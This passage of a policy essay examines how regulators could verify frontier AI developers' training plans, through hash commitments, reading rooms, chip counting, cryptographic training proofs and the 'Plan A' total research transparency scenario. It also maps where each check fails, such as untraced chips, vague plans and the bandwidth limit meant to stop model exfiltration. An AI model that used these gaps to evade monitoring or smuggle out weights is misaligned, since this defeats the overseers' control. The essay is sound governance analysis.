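The company could also commit to several plans at once. It might publish five hashes in January, for runs of five different sizes, then reveal only the plan that matched what it did. Allowing only one numbered commitment per period would prevent this. The company would publish "2027, first quarter" by January 15 and "2027, second quarter" by April 15, and an auditor would check the plan behind each one. A missing number would be obvious, and an extra hash wouldn't count. If plans changed between deadlines, the company could add a numbered amendment.

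A company could also number the lines within a plan. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses vector commitments, which tie each item in a list to its position. If line 1 always gave the size of a training run and line 2 its start date, the company could reveal line 2 to the public and line 1 only to a regulator, and it couldn't pass off one line as another. It would still need to add random numbers to stop people from guessing the hidden lines.

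A fixed form would also make it harder to write a plan so vague that it fits any outcome. For example, a commitment to train "one or more models of suitable size during the year" may be truthful, but it is too vague for an auditor to check.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that hashing depends on exactness, because two texts with the same meaning have different hashes if their wording differs slightly. A company couldn't open its commitment if it had converted its plan to another file format and deleted the original, or if it had lost the random number. The mathematics can't force a company to open its commitment, so a regulator should treat a lost number as a refusal.

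Developers may eventually be able to prove one fact about a plan without showing the rest. *zkLLMPoT* applies a similar idea to training, where a company convinces an auditor that a hidden table contains a certain value and the auditor learns nothing else about the table. A developer might use a related method to prove that its planned run was below a legal threshold without revealing the run's size. But the proof would cover only the number in the plan, and the company could still train something bigger.

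### Reading rooms and checks on the machines

Some companies may worry more about what happens to copies of a plan than about what an overseer learns from it. They could let officials read the plan in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, then check the officials' notes before they leave. Charnock and colleagues recommend a less restrictive approach, with companies sharing sensitive documents through encrypted systems like those auditors use in other industries.

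A reading room makes it harder to steal the whole plan, but readers can still remember a start date or the idea behind a new training method. The room also slows their work, because they can't easily show a puzzling passage to a colleague, or compare this quarter's plan with the last one unless both are there. If the company controls the room, it can swap a page between visits, but a published hash of the plan would let readers check that they had the same document each time. Evaluators embedded in a company avoid some of these difficulties because they can talk to the people who wrote the plan.

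Outsiders could also check a developer's plans by counting the chips it uses. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a planned training run of 10²⁷ operations over 120 days would need about 241,000 chips. If independent monitors found 350,000 chips training models, officials would know to ask about the other 109,000.

Researchers are working on ways to show what the chips were doing. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes that the developer keep a cryptographic record of every training step, and that outsiders occasionally challenge the developer to prove a step was genuine. In *OVIG* (2026), checkers pick random parts of the training after the developer has finished and committed to its records, so the developer can't prepare only those parts. If the developer had falsified 1 percent of a long run, checking 100 parts would catch it about 63 percent of the time, and checking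 300 about 95 percent.

This work is still at an early stage. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that proving how a company trained a model is much harder than proving that a finished model produced a certain answer, because training takes a long time and often involves randomness. OVIG depends on most of its checkers being honest, and it doesn't keep the training data private if there is a dispute. According to *IMMACULATE*, companies could instead use secure chips, which run at nearly full speed but require everyone to trust the hardware, or mathematical proofs, which give stronger guarantees but need much more computation.

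These methods show only a company's past and current activity, so an overseer can't use them to test a plan until training has begun. They also miss unmonitored machines. *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. If there were 20 million comparable chips in the world, the other 1.5 percent would be 300,000, enough for the developer's entire run. The same article estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres is one or two years away.

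### Publishing nearly everything

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let each other verify the slowdown. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo said the plan's first founding principle was to buy time and its second was "total research transparency".

Under this arrangement, the public could see nearly all the code, algorithms and experiments at every frontier developer as soon as the developer's own researchers could. Anyone could buy time on the research computers and run experiments. The finished models would stay locked away, even from the people who built them, along with customer data and much of the training data. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that this is safer than publishing the models, because criminals could remove a published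 model's safeguards fairly cheaply, whereas training a model from published code would take far more computing power.

To stop anyone smuggling a model out, the research data centres would send out only about one megabyte of data a second, and the public would get a copy of everything sent. Sending out a two-terabyte model would take the whole allowance for about 23 days.

The project describes four possible regimes:

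- **Total research transparency**, as above. The project guesses that about 67 percent of new algorithms would leak to secret projects outside the agreement.
- **Filtered transparency.** Researchers work inside a security boundary with American and Chinese auditors, who send out redacted reports. People can come and go, and what they remember goes with them. The guess is 47 percent.
- **Algorithmic security.** Researchers and auditors can't leave or send messages out, so the public has to trust the auditors. The guess is 14 percent.
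- **A ban on large-scale AI research.** Inspectors would check chips, and there would be no new research to disclose.

The project calls these estimates very rough and says it lacks security expertise. If the estimates are roughly right, almost half of the secrets would still leak under filtered transparency, which makes full publication seem less extreme than it does at first.

In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra argues for full publication, drawing on her experience with the questionnaire METR sent to four companies for its Frontier Risk Report. METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to the risk of misaligned AI, so it couldn't make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors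 without seeing the blueprints. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the answers. When the companies had finished their redactions and METR could talk to more people, considerations came up that the group had missed.

Cotra argues that if everything were in the open, outsiders wouldn't have to know in advance what to ask. They could check whether a company was following a rule by looking, and rival companies' researchers would have the expertise and the motive to report violations. A company would also find it much harder to train a model to serve its own interests in secret. She admits that the proposal would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

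Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objects that compulsory publication would reduce the incentive to invent better algorithms. The AI Futures Project replies that this is "a feature, not a bug", because it wants fewer new algorithms. Nobody can unlearn an algorithm once it exists, and a secret project could use it too. This reply answers Krier's objection only for people who already want AI to slow down.

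The remaining problem, that publishing would help rivals outside the agreement, seems the most serious. A government with hidden chips could read everyone else's discoveries without sharing its own. The project's answer depends on finding nearly all the chips and limiting how fast new algorithms appear. If either effort failed, nobody could take back what companies had already published.

Openness wouldn't settle what to do about a dangerous plan, either. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes how, in the scenario, a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery and the two countries' presidents bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it. Plan A has no formal procedure for such disputes. The essay also warns that the monitoring could let governments read most of what people ask AI systems to do. One of Plan A's authors replied that even an unstructured agreement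 would be better than the current situation, and that the plan could allow much more private use.

The project acknowledges that companies might also avoid safety research that could make them look bad. The public would see experiments as they happened, but would see plans only if people wrote them down in the shared systems, and managers could still discuss next year's training run in person.

The idea has some support inside the industry. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI said he loved the plan's push for more transparency, though he disagreed with other parts. One of the plan's authors wrote that the rest of the plan could work with weaker forms of transparency.

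### Comparing the options

| Method | What the overseer learns | When | Who else may learn it | What stops the company from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary or index | Trends and general aims | Every quarter | Everyone | Very little, unless a regulator has the real figures |
| Delayed publication | The original plan | After the launch | Everyone, once it matters less | Comparison with events, if the company can't rewrite the plan first |
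| Private report | Whatever the law requires | Before training, if the law requires that | Officials and anyone who steals a copy | Penalties and whistleblowers |
| Reading room | The full plan | Before training, if the company agrees | Anyone the readers tell | Expert questions and other records |
| Commitment | Nothing until the company opens it, then the exact text | On opening | Nobody else, unless the company allows it | The company can't change the text, but it can write a false one |
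| Checks on machines | How much computing the company uses, and perhaps for what | During or after training | Inspectors | Measurements, on machines they know about |
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | Immediately | Everyone, including rivals outside the agreement | Thousands of experts, including competitors |

The methods detect different kinds of deception. If the invented developer reported one training run and secretly prepared a second, a commitment wouldn't reveal it, but checks on the machines might once the second run started. If the company rewrote its January plan in October to hide that it had skipped a safety test, the commitment would expose the change, but measurements of the chips probably wouldn't.

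Commitments and chip counts would help little if a company planned to hand most of its research to its existing models and left this out of its report. An employee might reveal the omission, or an official might notice that the company had stopped hiring researchers. Total research transparency would show the change as it happened, but perhaps not before.

A regulator could combine several methods without adding much to the developer's burden, and companies disclose more when disclosure is less burdensome. On January 15 the developer would send its full plan to the regulator and publish the plan's hash. Officials would have 76 days to ask for changes before training began, and could then compare the plan with the chips in use. After the November launch, the developer would publish the plan and the random number, but keep its new training methods in a separate file with its own hash. Anyone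 could then confirm that the published plan was the one officials had received in January.
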